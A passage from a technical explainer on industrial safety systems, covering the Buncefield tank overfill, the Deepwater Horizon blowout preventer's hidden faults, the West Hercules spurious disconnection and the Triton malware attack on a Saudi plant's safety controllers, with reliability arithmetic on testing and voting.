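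An isolation valve on the inlet pipe can stop fuel from entering a tank, and one on the outlet pipe can keep a fire from drawing on the tank's contents. Some pipes at Buncefield broke and leaked fuel onto ground that had no bund. A valve close to the tank limits such a leak to the fuel already in the pipe, if the valve survives the fire and people can close it from a safe distance. The Process Safety Leadership Group asked for fire-resistant valves on both pipes. On new petrol tanks, it expects the outlet valve to be remotely operated and to close if its power fails.

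Bunds contain liquid but do little against vapour. Many at Buncefield also leaked, because the fire destroyed the sealant in their joints and hot pipes expanded and broke the walls they passed through. One bund with metal strips built into its joints leaked very little, although it was in the fire. Firefighters used 68 million litres of water and 786,000 litres of foam concentrate, which added to the liquid that had to be contained. Burning petrol floats on water, so it can spill over the wall of an overfull bund and spread the fire. The loss of power had stopped the pumps that might have drained the bunds. Contaminated liquid ran along a road as far as the M1 motorway bridge, and pollutants reached the chalk that holds the area's groundwater.

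### What Britain required afterwards

Five companies were convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Response to the Buncefield incident*. TAV and Motherwell were fined only £1,000 each.

The main technical standard is the Process Safety Leadership Group's 2009 report. It is guidance, but a company that follows it will normally comply with the law, and one that does not has to justify its alternative. The strictest requirements apply to petrol tanks that have walls higher than 5 metres and fill faster than 100 cubic metres an hour. Companies had six months to compare their existing tanks with the standard and nine months to agree improvements with the regulators.

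Each of these tanks needs an overfill prevention system rated at least SIL 1. The system should preferably be automatic, and physically and electrically separate from the gauge. A company that relies on an operator instead has to show that this is as safe. The depot receiving the fuel must also be able to stop the flow without help from a distant terminal.

Operators may no longer use the high alarm to control routine filling, and companies have to set each level according to the time people or equipment need to respond. In one of the group's examples, a tank 20 metres high holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour. An automatic shutdown takes two minutes, in which 40 cubic metres flow in and the level rises 8 centimetres, so the shutdown has to start at 19.92 metres. The alarm sounds 20 centimetres lower, which gives the operator five minutes to respond. These margins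 are narrow and depend on knowing the flow rate, which the Buncefield supervisors did not know.

Gas detectors might also have warned the control room, and the investigation board recommended that companies consider them. No British fuel depot had them in 2009, and the Process Safety Leadership Group doubted that they would detect petrol vapour reliably. It suggested detectors for spilled liquid instead. Even a prompt warning has limited value in still air, because the cloud can remain explosive for some time after the flow stops.

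SIL 1 is a modest minimum, and a site's own risk assessment may call for more. At its weakest, it is no more reliable than a typical operator answering an alarm. Tank 912 already had an automatic switch that was separate from its gauge, so a rule requiring only separate equipment would have changed little. The requirements for regular testing, control of changes and investigation of every failure are more important. To prevent a repeat of Buncefield, the test procedure also has to include a check that the switch is back in service, preferably by someone other than the technician who tested it.

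## Deepwater Horizon, 2010: an emergency system with hidden faults

The emergency system of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon lay under about 1,500 metres of water, whereas the overfill switch at Buncefield was a single device near the top of a tank, where a technician could reach it. The rig's designers had duplicated nearly all of the emergency system's electronics, but on 20 April 2010 both halves of the system had faults that nobody on the rig knew about.

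The rig was working for the oil company BP on the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when oil and gas escaped and exploded. The accident killed 11 people and seriously injured 17, and the well leaked for 87 days, according to *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014) from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The Board's main account of the emergency system is *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), which draws on tests and calculations in the *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014) by Engineering Services, an engineering contractor.

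### The evening of 20 April

BP's staff and the crew of Transocean, the rig's owner, had misread a pressure test and believed that cement had sealed the bottom of the well. From 20:00 the crew pumped in seawater to replace the heavier drilling mud, as planned. At about 20:51 the pressure in the well fell below that of the fluid in the rock, and oil and gas began to flow in. The crew did not respond until mud spilled onto the rig floor about 50 minutes later.

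At 21:43 the crew closed an annular preventer, which failed to seal, probably because the flow had eroded its rubber. They also closed the diverter, but it was in its normal setting, which sent the flow to a separator on the rig instead of overboard. The flow exceeded the separator's capacity. At 21:47 the crew closed a pipe ram, which sealed the space around the drill pipe, but the riser above it already held a large amount of gas, which exploded at 21:49.

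A few minutes later somebody pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have cut the pipe, sealed the well and released the rig. Nothing happened, almost certainly because the explosion had destroyed the cables that carried the command to the seabed. That left the automatic system, known as the deadman, to seal the well.

### How the deadman worked

Only one ram in the blowout preventer could both cut the drill pipe and seal the well, the blind shear ram. The deadman existed to close it when the rig no longer could. Two control pods on the preventer, one blue and one yellow, each monitored three conditions after the crew had armed the system:

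- loss of electric power and communication from the rig
- loss of contact with the other pod
- loss of hydraulic pressure from the rig

All three conditions had to hold at once, because a blind shear ram that closes unnecessarily can cut the drill string during normal work.

Each pod contained two computers, A and B, each with its own 9-volt battery. If the three conditions held, either computer could open a valve that released high-pressure fluid from storage bottles on the preventer and drove the ram shut. The two computers shared a 27-volt battery that supplied the power to open the valve. The valve had two wire coils, one for each computer. Current in either coil alone could produce a magnetic field that lifted an iron plunger and opened the valve.

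Any one of the four computers should therefore have been able to close the ram. Investigators later found the pods in this condition:

| | Blue pod | Yellow pod |
|---|---|---|
| 9-volt battery, computer A | Good | Good |
| 9-volt battery, computer B | Good | Probably too weak on the night |
| Shared 27-volt battery | Flat | Good |
| Valve for the blind shear ram | Wired correctly | One coil reversed |

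### The blue pod's battery

Technicians who traced the blue pod's circuits in 2011 found wires missing, broken, disconnected or in the wrong place. Engineering Services infers that these faults made computer A's deadman circuit behave as if the rig's power and communication had already failed. In that state, the circuit connects the 27-volt battery to two pressure sensors to check whether hydraulic pressure has also been lost. The check normally takes a few seconds. In the blue pod, it probably began when the crew lowered the preventer to the seabed on 8 February, 71 days before the blowout.

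The contractor estimates that the sensors and a relay could have used up to 80 percent of the battery's useful capacity, but its other figures suggest a greater drain. At the current it reports, about 31 milliamperes, a new battery rated at 42 amp-hours would have run out in about 57 days, two weeks before the accident. When a ship brought the pod up in July, the 27-volt battery read 7.6 volts.

Transocean argued that the battery ran down after the blue pod had closed the ram. That is hard to believe, since one complete deadman sequence uses only about 1.5 percent of the battery's capacity.

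The battery was also old. Cameron, which built the preventer, recommended replacing batteries after a year of operation, and the blue pod's were installed in November 2007. Transocean's investigators gave the date as April 2009, apparently because they were looking at the wrong pod. The rig had three interchangeable pods, and the one in the blue position was probably the spare. The rig's records identified the pods inconsistently, by number, colour or position on the preventer.

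### Two faults that cancelled out

In the yellow pod, someone had connected one of the valve's coils the wrong way round. When both coils received current, their magnetic fields opposed each other, so the plunger stayed down and the valve stayed shut. The valve opened normally with current in either coil alone, so a technician who tested the coils one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

Cameron's and Transocean's instructions for rebuilt valves both included a test with both coils on. Emails suggest that Transocean staff rebuilt this valve on the rig, but the company could not find a record of the test. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board would prefer a connector that cannot be assembled wrongly. The manufacturer of the Buncefield switch adopted a similar remedy when it added a pin to the switch's test lever.

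The yellow pod should therefore have failed, but the Board thinks a second fault allowed it to work. Computer B's 9-volt battery was nearly dead. If the battery could not start the computer, only coil A received current and, with nothing opposing it, opened the valve.

Laboratory tests support this. In the first full test of the recovered pod, the ram closed only after a delay, which the investigators conclude was because the valve stayed shut until computer B's battery gave out. The ram closed promptly in the next two tests. The laboratory was at about 21°C and the seabed at about 2°C. Cold weakens a battery, so one that barely worked in the laboratory had probably failed on the seabed. Heat from the electronics reduces this temperature difference, as one witness put the temperature inside the housing at about 16°C.

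Nobody measured the battery that night, so Engineering Services considered the possibility that both computers worked but switched on their coils at slightly different moments. In tests on a similar valve, a gap of more than a quarter of a second could open the valve in short pulses, and a gap of three seconds could keep it open for about 12 seconds out of 30. The contractor could not say how far such pulses would have moved the ram, and it rates this explanation as less likely.

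Even finding the reversed coil took a long time. The technicians used portable test units with switches that seemed to select one coil or both. The first round of laboratory tests gave contradictory results, and only the second showed that the units did the opposite of what their users believed.

Replacing computer B's weak battery would have been sensible maintenance, but it would probably have disabled the yellow pod. A repair can expose a fault that another fault was hiding, so the whole function needs testing after any part of it changes.

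### The ram closed on bent pipe

According to the Board, the deadman did activate the blind shear ram on 20 April, but the drill pipe had bent towards the wall of the preventer and part of it lay outside the blades. The ram squeezed that part between two flat steel faces and could not close fully. It also punctured the pipe, which reopened a well that the pipe ram had sealed minutes earlier.

The Board explains the bend by a mechanism called effective compression. No pipe is perfectly straight, and the outer side of a curve is slightly longer than the inner side. High pressure inside the pipe pushes harder on the longer side because it has more area, which bends the pipe further. If the pressure outside is much lower, the pipe can buckle even when nothing is pushing on its ends. When the pipe ram closed, it trapped the well's pressure below it, but that pressure still reached the inside of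 the drill pipe. Outside the pipe, above the ram, the pressure was falling as the riser emptied onto the rig.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* (2014) calculates the effect minute by minute. Just before the pipe ram sealed at 21:47, the effective compression was equivalent to about 3 tonnes. At 21:48 it was 34 tonnes, roughly the load at which the pipe would buckle, and by the time of the explosion it was 48 tonnes. To seal on pipe in that position, the ram would have needed a closing pressure of more than 378 bar, but the preventer could supply only 276 bar. Once the pipe had bent, even pods in perfect condition would not have stopped the leak.

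The calculation depends on how many pipe rams the crew had closed. The pipe buckles at about 34 tonnes with only the middle ram closed, and at about 50 tonnes with the upper ram closed as well. The second figure is slightly more than the model's estimate of 48 tonnes at the moment of the explosion. The contractor argues that two closed rams would have held the pipe straighter than investigators found it, and that sea pressure closed the upper ram later. Transocean's investigators concluded that the crew had closed both.

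### The rival account

The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) finds it more likely that the blind shear ram closed on the morning of 22 April, some 34 hours after the explosion, when an underwater vehicle cut a plunger on the preventer to trigger another emergency function, called autoshear. The report's main evidence is that nobody saw the flow drop after the explosion. If the blind shear ram had crushed the pipe then, and the pipe ram was sealing the space around it, the flow should have fallen at least briefly.

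This argument holds only if oil and gas were already flowing up the drill pipe. The Academy thinks the first explosion broke the pipe, which would have let them through. The Board assumes that the pipe was still holding pressure when the ram closed. In that case the well was sealed, and the ram started a flow instead of reducing one, so there was no drop in flow to see. The bend also depends on the Board's assumption, because it was elastic and the pipe would have straightened once the load was gone. With the pipe open at the top, it would have stayed buckled only if the flow rate was high enough.

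The Academy also suggests a different cause for the bend, that about 61 tonnes of drill pipe above the preventer pressed down once the rig no longer supported it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objects that weight compresses a pipe only if something below holds the pipe up. The closed pipe ram would have had to hold about 81 tonnes by friction alone. Anecdotal estimates from the field place that friction at 5 to 14 tonnes, but the investigators found no published measurements, and BP and Cameron did not provide the data the Board requested. The Board considers the weight theory unlikely but does not rule it out.

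The Board had the complete results of the 2011 tests, which other investigators lacked when they wrote, and its evidence on the wiring is strong. Its evidence on timing is weaker because data from the rig stopped at the first explosion, so the crucial moments can only be reconstructed with models. Both accounts agree that the blind shear ram failed to seal the well, regardless of when it closed. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council adds that a working ram would probably not have prevented the first explosions, because the gas was already in the riser, but the rig might have stayed afloat and the spill would probably have been small.

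### The arithmetic of hidden faults

The condition of the pods still matters, because the pipe might have been straight in another emergency. The protection a duplicated system gives depends heavily on how often it is tested.

Suppose hidden faults occur at a rate λ, and τ is the time between tests. The chance of a fault during one interval is about λτ. The fault may begin at any moment in the interval, so on average it is present for half of it. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore about

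λτ / 2

With two independent pods, both must be faulty. At a time t after the last test, the chance of that is about (λt)², and its average over the whole interval is

(λτ)² / 3

Both formulas are approximations that hold when λτ is well below 1. In a hypothetical example, each pod develops a disabling fault once in 50 years on average, so λ is 0.02 a year.

| Average probability of failure on demand | Tested every year | Untested for ten years |
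|---|---|---|
| One pod | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Two pods, all faults independent | 0.00013 | 0.013 |
| Two pods, a tenth of faults strike both | 0.0011 | 0.02 |

One pod tested every year is slightly more reliable than two pods left untested for ten years, so adding a second pod does not make up for neglecting both.

The last row includes common-cause faults, which strike both pods at once. Such faults make the two pods behave like a single pod, so they add 0.1 × λτ/2 to the total. With yearly tests they add 0.001, about nine-tenths of the total. In a well-tested system, a third pod would therefore help little, and engineers gain more by finding what the pods have in common.

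On Deepwater Horizon, both pods worked the same blind shear ram and, according to the Academy, shared a shuttle valve on the way to it. Their faults were different, but the same apparent lack of testing hid both. Engineering Services found no evidence that anyone had tested the deadman before the preventer went down to the well. People who maintain two pods with the same habits can easily leave a fault in each, so a common-cause share of a tenth is probably too low for such mistakes.

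The formulas also assume that each pod is sound just after a test. But a valve with a reversed coil has a probability of failure of 1 from the day of the repair until somebody runs the right test. The blue pod's battery shows another gap. It could have tested healthy in early February, but it was probably flat by mid-April. A yearly battery test would have missed that, but a wiring test would have caught it.

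Even if the pods work, the blind shear ram may fail to cut the pipe. For most of the drilling at Macondo, the crew used pipe 168 millimetres across, thicker than the 140-millimetre pipe in the preventer on 20 April. By Cameron's later published formulas, the blind shear ram could not reliably cut the thicker pipe, although it had done so once in 2003. Transocean knew of the limit and had a procedure in which a stronger ram cut the pipe first and the blind shear ram then sealed the well. The deadman could not perform those two steps in sequence. If the ram fails to cut and seal 1 time in 20 (another invented figure), the whole system fails at least that often, however many pods it has.

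A protection layer that works can also interfere with the next one. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the pipe ram sealed the well but in doing so bent the pipe that the blind shear ram then had to cut. The Board also reports that if the annular preventer had sealed, the pressure trapped beneath it would probably have been too high for the blind shear ram to cut even a centred pipe.

### What the rules required

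In 2010, US rules did not require rigs of this type to have a deadman, and neither the rules nor recommended industry practice required testing one. Crews did have to test the main parts of the preventer every week, including the blind shear ram. But crews could close the ram through either a low-pressure circuit for routine use or a high-pressure circuit for emergencies, each with its own valve. The weekly test used the low-pressure circuit, so the ram could pass every time while the reversed coil in the high-pressure circuit went unnoticed.

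In 2003 the regulator commissioned a study from West Engineering Services. The study, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes, found that there was no way to check whether a deadman worked, and that the first sign of a fault would be the deadman's failure in an emergency.

After the accident, the regulator required a deadman on every rig that holds its position with thrusters, as Deepwater Horizon did. Crews had to test it on the rig and again once the preventer was on the wellhead, but the rules did not specify a method. The industry standard, the 2012 edition of the American Petroleum Institute's Standard 53, called for a test each time before the preventer was lowered, and a test on the seabed at commissioning or within five years of the previous one.

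In 2014 the Board objected to the standard's test method, which told crews to cut off power and hydraulic pressure from the whole preventer and see whether the deadman worked. The preventer passes if any one of its four computers closes the ram, so the test can miss up to three failed computers, and the preventer from Deepwater Horizon could have passed it.

Suppose each pod fails at the invented rate of one fault in 50 years, and a crew tests the whole system every year. If the ram closes in each of the first nine years, there is still about a 28 percent chance that one pod is already dead. The average probability of failure on demand in the tenth year is then about 0.003, some twenty times as high as if the crew had tested each pod separately.

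Cameron's factory procedure tested each computer separately, twice. In the first test, the technician cuts power, checks that nothing happens for 30 seconds, then removes hydraulic pressure and expects the deadman to act within 15 seconds. The second test reverses the order. The blue pod would have behaved correctly in the first test, but in the second its deadman would have acted as soon as the technician removed the pressure, because the pod already registered the power as lost. The paperwork for the pod's 2007 overhaul contains a completed factory test, with each step initialled but without the usual signature. Engineering Services cannot explain how the pod appears to have passed.

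The rig's crew could not have carried out this procedure from their control panels, which could not test the four computers individually. They would have needed a portable test unit, with the blowout preventer on deck. The Board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute add tests of the duplicated controls to its standard. The requirements described here are as of June 2014, and the regulator has since amended its rules.

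Better instruments could reveal faults sooner. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council found that the preventer could confirm that it had received a command, but had no sensors to show whether a ram had moved or the condition of the batteries. A simple voltage reading would not have been enough, because both of the yellow pod's 9-volt batteries read 8.85 volts when technicians first measured them after the accident. Only a test under load showed that one of them was failing.

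## West Hercules, 2019: a safety system that acted without cause

On the evening of 16 January 2019, an emergency system disconnected the drilling rig West Hercules from a well in the Barents Sea, in good weather and with the well under control. Engineers call it spurious activation when a safety system acts without any danger. This is the opposite of the problem on Deepwater Horizon, where hidden faults could have kept the emergency system from acting when the crew needed it.

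### A false signal in a calm sea

Seadrill's rig West Hercules, held in place by thrusters, was drilling an exploration well for Equinor in 293 metres of water. If thrusters fail or a storm overpowers them, a rig drifts while the riser still ties it to the seabed, and the strain can damage the riser or the wellhead. The crew prevents this by disconnecting. The upper part of the blowout preventer, called the lower marine riser package, unlatches and lifts off with the riser, and the lower part stays behind to close the well.

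West Hercules also had an automatic disconnect system (ADS), designed to disconnect the rig if it drifted and had lost communication with the preventer. The system was fitted to a flexible joint in the riser. According to PSA's *Investigation of the incident in well 7132/2-1* (2019), it sent a disconnection signal if the joint's angle exceeded six degrees. With a straight riser at that depth, the rig would have to drift about 31 metres to reach that angle.

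The sea moved the rig up and down by only 0.4 metres that evening, but the ADS sent its signal anyway because its trigger valve was incorrectly installed. The sequence that follows takes about 55 seconds. The crew heard an unusual noise as the rig moved, then noticed they were losing fluid, and a camera showed that the riser had come loose. PSA's summary puts the disconnection at 22:46, but its account of the evening puts the noise at 22:51.

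Disconnection also closes the blind shear ram. At that moment the crew was lowering eight-inch drill collars through the preventer. These thick, heavy pipes put weight on the bit, and the ram could not cut them. It crushed one and stuck partly open.

### Why the well was safe that day

The crew had lined the well with steel casing, cemented it and tested it under pressure, and a cement plug closed the bottom. No rock containing oil or gas was exposed, and the riser held only seawater. Nobody was hurt, and the consequences were lost time and a damaged ram.

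The next two sections of the well could have reached oil or gas, and Equinor planned to drill them without a riser margin, which is enough extra weight in the mud to hold back the fluid in the rock even after the mud in the riser has gone. If the mud weighed 1,200 kilograms per cubic metre and the riser reached 25 metres above the sea (both figures are invented), the mud in the riser would add about 37.5 bar to the pressure in the well. After a disconnection, the seawater above the preventer would add only about 29.5 bar. A well with 5 bar to spare would then be 3 bar short, and fluid would flow in from the rock.

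The blind shear ram is meant to stop that flow, but it cannot seal around a drill collar. One false signal would therefore have removed the first barrier when the second could not work.

Seadrill's investigators stressed that the ram was unlikely to close on something it could not cut. PSA replied that this had just happened, and that Seadrill had not described the full potential of the incident. Seadrill is probably right that it is unlikely, since collars spend little time in the preventer. But a driller who disconnects by hand can first try to move the collars out of the way, whereas the ADS responded to an angle and had no information about what was in the preventer.

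An earlier false disconnection caused an open well to release crude oil. In February 2000 the US offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), told companies to guard their disconnect buttons after somebody on a drillship had pressed the wrong one. Days later, a subsea engineer on the rig Ocean Concord in the Gulf of Mexico touched the disconnect button while drilling holes in a control panel to mount a guard plate. *Investigation of Riser Disconnect and Blowout* (Dykes, Trocquet and Josey, 2001) reports that the riser lost about 806 barrels of mud. The well then released another 150 barrels of mud and 150 to 200 barrels of crude oil.

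The rig had no backup system for closing the well. The crew needed more than four hours to lower the riser package back into place and close a pipe ram. The engineer had known that the riser would lose its mud, but not that the well would flow. Nobody had done a risk assessment, and the panel was live because he did not know he could lock it out.

### How the valve came to be wrong

West Hercules had carried the ADS from 2012 to 2014, when Seadrill removed it and put it in storage. Equinor ordered its return in May 2018. The supplier, Future Production, recertified the equipment and tested it at the factory in October, with the classification society DNV GL present. Seadrill's staff then installed it with nobody from the supplier on board, although they had little experience with it and no training.

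About three months before the installation, Seadrill held a hazard review, a meeting to identify what could go wrong with the job. Neither Future Production nor Equinor took part. The participants noted that the procedures lacked critical information, yet they accepted several risks without checking that the countermeasures worked. They counted the 2012 installation as a risk-reducing measure, even though much had changed since. They did not consider training or workload, and nobody revisited the review before the work began.

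The subsea crew had a heavy workload. On top of their normal work on the preventer, they had to install the ADS and a second new system, which measures loads on the wellhead. Seadrill had laid the rig up for a year and a half until 2018 and then assembled a crew again. The onshore specialist who first led the project had left it by the installation phase. PSA found no certain link between the incident and cost-cutting, but it noted that the new contract demanded more work than earlier ones at a relatively low day rate.

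The crew had one clear chance to catch the fault, when their measurements during installation did not match the factory results. PSA thinks this mismatch should have stopped the job. It also leaves some uncertainty about the condition of the ADS when it arrived on the rig. A written procedure with the expected values, and an instruction to stop if the measurements differed, would probably have helped more than a second review meeting.

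PSA found six breaches of the regulations. Five were by Seadrill and one was by Equinor, which had not checked that its contractor could do the work. PSA gave both companies until 29 May 2019 to explain what they would do about the breaches.

### Either, both, or two of three

A safety function can fail by not acting when it is needed or by acting when it is not. Guarding against one error often makes the other more likely. Designers usually balance the two with voting, which requires several separate channels (sensors, each with its own path to the final action) to agree before the system acts.

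Suppose one channel fails to act 1 time in 100 and activates falsely once in ten years. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the formulas for calculating the results for other arrangements. These results assume that technicians test all the channels at the same time, as in the example of the two pods on Deepwater Horizon, and that a channel stuck on a false signal is repaired after a month.

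| Channels that must call for action | Fails when needed | Activates falsely | Fails when needed, a tenth of faults shared | Activates falsely, a tenth of faults shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1 in 100 | Every 10 years | 1 in 100 | Every 10 years |
| Either of two | 1 in 7,500 | Every 5 years | 1 in 900 | Every 5 years |
| Both of two | 1 in 50 | Every 600 years | 1 in 50 | Every 90 years |
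| Two of three | 1 in 2,500 | Every 200 years | 1 in 750 | Every 70 years |

With two channels, the designer has to choose which error to reduce. If either channel can act alone, the function still works when one is dead, but there are twice as many sources of false signals. If both must agree, a single false signal has no effect, but one dead channel disables the function. Requiring two out of three channels to agree takes three sets of equipment, but it reduces both errors compared with a single channel, so it is a common choice where a false shutdown is expensive.

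The last two columns allow for common-cause faults, which matter as much for false activations as for failures to act. Voting helps against random failures, but the fault on West Hercules was an installation mistake. Three trigger valves would have been little better than one if the same crew had installed them all in the same wrong way, without a procedure.

False activations also affect safety, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rig really needs an emergency disconnection once in ten years, oil-bearing rock is exposed a quarter of the time, and a twentieth of the time the preventer contains something the ram can't cut. With one channel, the rig fails to disconnect when needed about once in 1,000 years. About once in 800 years, it disconnects falsely while the rock is exposed and the preventer contains something the ram can't cut.

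If either of two channels can trigger a disconnection alone, missed disconnections fall to one in 75,000 years, but the worst kind of false disconnection happens every 400 years. Counting both errors, the rig is slightly less safe than with one channel. If two of three channels must agree, the combined error rate is about once in 10,000 years, or roughly once in 3,200 if a tenth of the faults are shared. These figures leave out a real drift-off while collars are in the preventer, a risk that voting cannot reduce.

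Safety standards do not make this trade-off easy to see. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that IEC 61508 classes spurious activation as a "safe failure", on the view that it takes the equipment to its safe state. On Ocean Concord, however, the disconnected state was the dangerous one. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, requires companies to set a maximum rate of false trips for each safety function, but Ye writes that engineers often ignore this because they are preoccupied with the SIL.

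### How added protection adds failures

Other systems can't stop an independent safety system from activating by mistake, so each one added is another source of false activations. The deadman on Deepwater Horizon limited them by requiring three conditions at once, whereas on West Hercules one faulty valve was enough to cause one.

Requiring a second condition before the ADS activates would be an improvement, provided the condition came from the seabed, for instance from another angle sensor on the joint. Confirmation from the rig's positioning system that the rig had moved would have blocked the signal in a calm sea. But the ADS exists for the case in which the rig can no longer communicate with the preventer, so that confirmation might not arrive when the ADS was needed.

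Seadrill's organisation also did not sufficiently understand how the new ADS interacted with existing equipment. A disconnection by the ADS would close the blind shear ram even with the preventer's control system in a mode where the ram should stay open. Staff who believe they have switched a function off may plan work on that assumption, which makes a false activation more dangerous than if they knew it could happen.

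Accidental disconnections were already a familiar problem. MMS's *Human Engineering Factors Result in Increasing Number of Riser Disconnects* (2005) lists eleven cases from January 2000 to March 2005. Going by its descriptions, four followed a real loss of position, one involved a broken riser and six were accidental. In one of the accidental cases, a failed circuit card lowered the supply voltage, and the control program started the emergency sequence although nobody had ordered it. In two others, workers had connected hydraulic lines incorrectly.

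*Unplanned Emergency Disconnect Sequence (EDS) of the Lower Marine Riser Package* (2012), from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), one of the successors to MMS, describes a later case. Electricians opened a driller's control panel with the power still on to find a network fault. The disturbance started the emergency disconnect sequence, which closed rams on a logging cable and released about 849 barrels of fluid from the riser. The manufacturer had already warned that this could happen, and it was the third such event with that type of circuit board. As on West Hercules, the well was cased and tested.

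US federal regulations (eCFR) now address accidental disconnection by operators. They require barriers on the control panels and two-handed operation of critical functions, which is a both-of-two arrangement. These measures do not protect against a false signal that arises inside the panel or on the seabed.

### Needed disconnections

Fourteen months later, another Seadrill rig showed why rigs should keep automatic disconnection. In March 2020 West Mira was drilling in 303 metres of water in the Norwegian Sea when large waves pushed it about 24 metres from the well. Its ADS, set to five degrees, disconnected the riser. The blind shear ram cut the drill string and closed the well, and the mud was heavy enough to hold back the well's pressure without the riser. About 50 cubic metres of oil-based mud went into the sea.

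The crew was surprised because its guidelines equated five degrees with a drift of 28.4 metres. PSA's *Investigation of the unintentional disconnection of the LMRP on West Mira* (2020) explains that this figure treated the riser as a straight line, ignoring its bending and the rig's tilt. A separate analysis of the riser had found that disconnection had to be complete before the rig drifted 27 metres. If the ADS had waited for 28.4 metres, as the crew expected, it would have acted too late. An automatic disconnection on West Mira took 14 seconds, compared with about 35 for one the crew started.

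PSA still blames the operation for creating the need for the ADS. The crew had kept drilling for hours after the weather exceeded the rig's limits and had not adjusted the anchor lines, partly because the winches and the drilling equipment could not draw power at the same time.

Crews still need the emergency disconnect function. BSEE's *Blackout and Weather-Driven EDS Incidents Underscore the Need for Stronger Operational Discipline* (2025) describes two recent emergency disconnections. In one, a seaman doing routine maintenance blacked out the ship by operating the diesel generators' closing valves on the wrong panel, about three metres from the right one. In the other, a waterspout brought unforecast winds of about 60 knots.

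Safety systems have also been unavailable when needed. *Case Study of Emergency Disconnect Sequence in the Gulf of Mexico* (Fleece, 2015) describes a drillship that began to drift in 2012 after a button put part of its positioning system into manual control. The driller was ordered to disconnect but couldn't, because the crew had just tested the deadman and the preventer still had no power or hydraulic pressure. The ship drifted 59 metres before regaining control. In water more than 1,000 metres deep, that bent the joint by less than four degrees. In 300 metres of water, the same drift would have bent it by about 11 degrees. The deadman still needs testing, but testing it on the seabed can temporarily prevent the ship from disconnecting.

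### When the safe state is dangerous

A shutdown is hazardous when the state it leads to is safe only under conditions that may not hold. Disconnecting a rig is safe if the mud can hold back the well's pressure without the riser, or if the ram can seal the well. Both conditions change during drilling, so disconnecting can be harmless one day and cause a blowout a week later.

Stopping one part of a process while the rest keeps running can also be hazardous. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a safety valve that closes by mistake on the outlet of a production separator, the vessel that splits oil, gas and water. Fluid keeps arriving from the wells, so the level or pressure rises until another protection layer has to respond to a real hazard.

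Restarting is risky even after a shutdown that went well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) cites an industry estimate that process safety incidents occur five times more often during start-up than in normal operation. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2024) warns that an emergency shutdown may leave valves and equipment in different positions than a normal shutdown would, so operators who follow the usual restart procedure may begin from the wrong assumptions. Ye notes that frequent false trips also make operators lose trust in the safety function. They may then bypass it, temporarily or permanently, which leaves the plant without that protection when it is needed.

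Some operations have an intermediate option, such as the temporary safe mode in which drilling software holds a well until the driller takes over. A riser is either connected or not, so the crew's choices are mostly about timing. After Ocean Concord, MMS told companies not to make changes that could impair the riser or the preventer while a well could flow. For a new automatic system, this means installing and testing it while the casing is closed, when a false activation causes a few days' delay and a damaged ram. The ADS on West Hercules failed during such a period, but by luck, since PSA describes the moment of activation as arbitrary.

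## Triton, 2017: malicious software in a plant's safety controllers

In 2017, intruders put faulty software into the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, causing the system to shut the plant down twice. Security researchers named the software Triton, or Trisis. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes the attack as the first designed to allow physical damage and loss of life if a plant ran in an unsafe condition.

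### Two shutdowns

American prosecutors did not name the plant. According to Hart Energy, the British government said it was in Saudi Arabia, and earlier reports had identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea coast. Fortune (2022) reported that the plant handled sulphur, which posed a risk of explosion if staff did not regulate the process properly.

The intruders began with phishing, deceptive messages that trick staff into letting an attacker in, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War*. They moved from the office network to the network that runs the plant, and then to the safety controllers, the computers that trigger an emergency shutdown. Schneider Electric made the controllers, and Dark Reading reports that six were infected.

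The intruders used Triton in June and again in August. Bugs in Triton led several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant went to its safe state. The investigation after the August shutdown uncovered both Triton and the intruders. After they were discovered, the intruders came back and got into a file server to find out how the company was responding.

Safety controllers check themselves for internal faults and shut the plant down if they find one. These checks are mainly meant to catch broken electronics, but here they also caught badly written malware. A version without the bugs might have passed, and the intruders would have kept what the FBI calls complete remote control of the safety system. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* says the intruders designed Triton to make the system run unsafely while it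 appeared to work normally.

The intruders apparently went undetected after the June shutdown, which gave them about two more months. Plants sometimes have false trips, and each lost day costs money, so staff are tempted to settle on a plausible cause and restart. After a trip that nobody can explain, technicians should first copy the software in the controllers and compare it with an approved version stored offline.

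### Sanctions and charges

In October 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a Russian state institute that it held responsible for building Triton. In March 2022 the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer there, and the government offered a $10 million reward for information. A week later the Treasury added Gladkikh and two of the institute's leaders to its sanctions list. The charges are allegations, and no court is likely to test them while US authorities cannot arrest Gladkikh.

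Being discovered in Saudi Arabia did not deter the group. According to the indictment, it spent part of 2018 studying similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the company that owned them. It is less clear whether the sanctions deterred it, but in March 2022, 17 months after the first of them, the FBI warned that the institute was still targeting the energy sector. John Hultquist, whose firm Mandiant investigated the attack, described a more modest aim for the charges than stopping the group. He said that by making them public, the United States had "let them know that we know who they are".

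### When one intruder reaches several layers

The layer calculation multiplies failure probabilities, which assumes that the failures are accidental. An intruder can make several layers fail at once and then cause the upset they were meant to stop. In an invented example, a dangerous pressure surge might happen by accident once in ten years, while an intruder might take over both the control system and the safety instrumented system and cause a surge on purpose once in 1,000 years.

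| | Accidental surge | Surge caused by an intruder |
|---|---|---|
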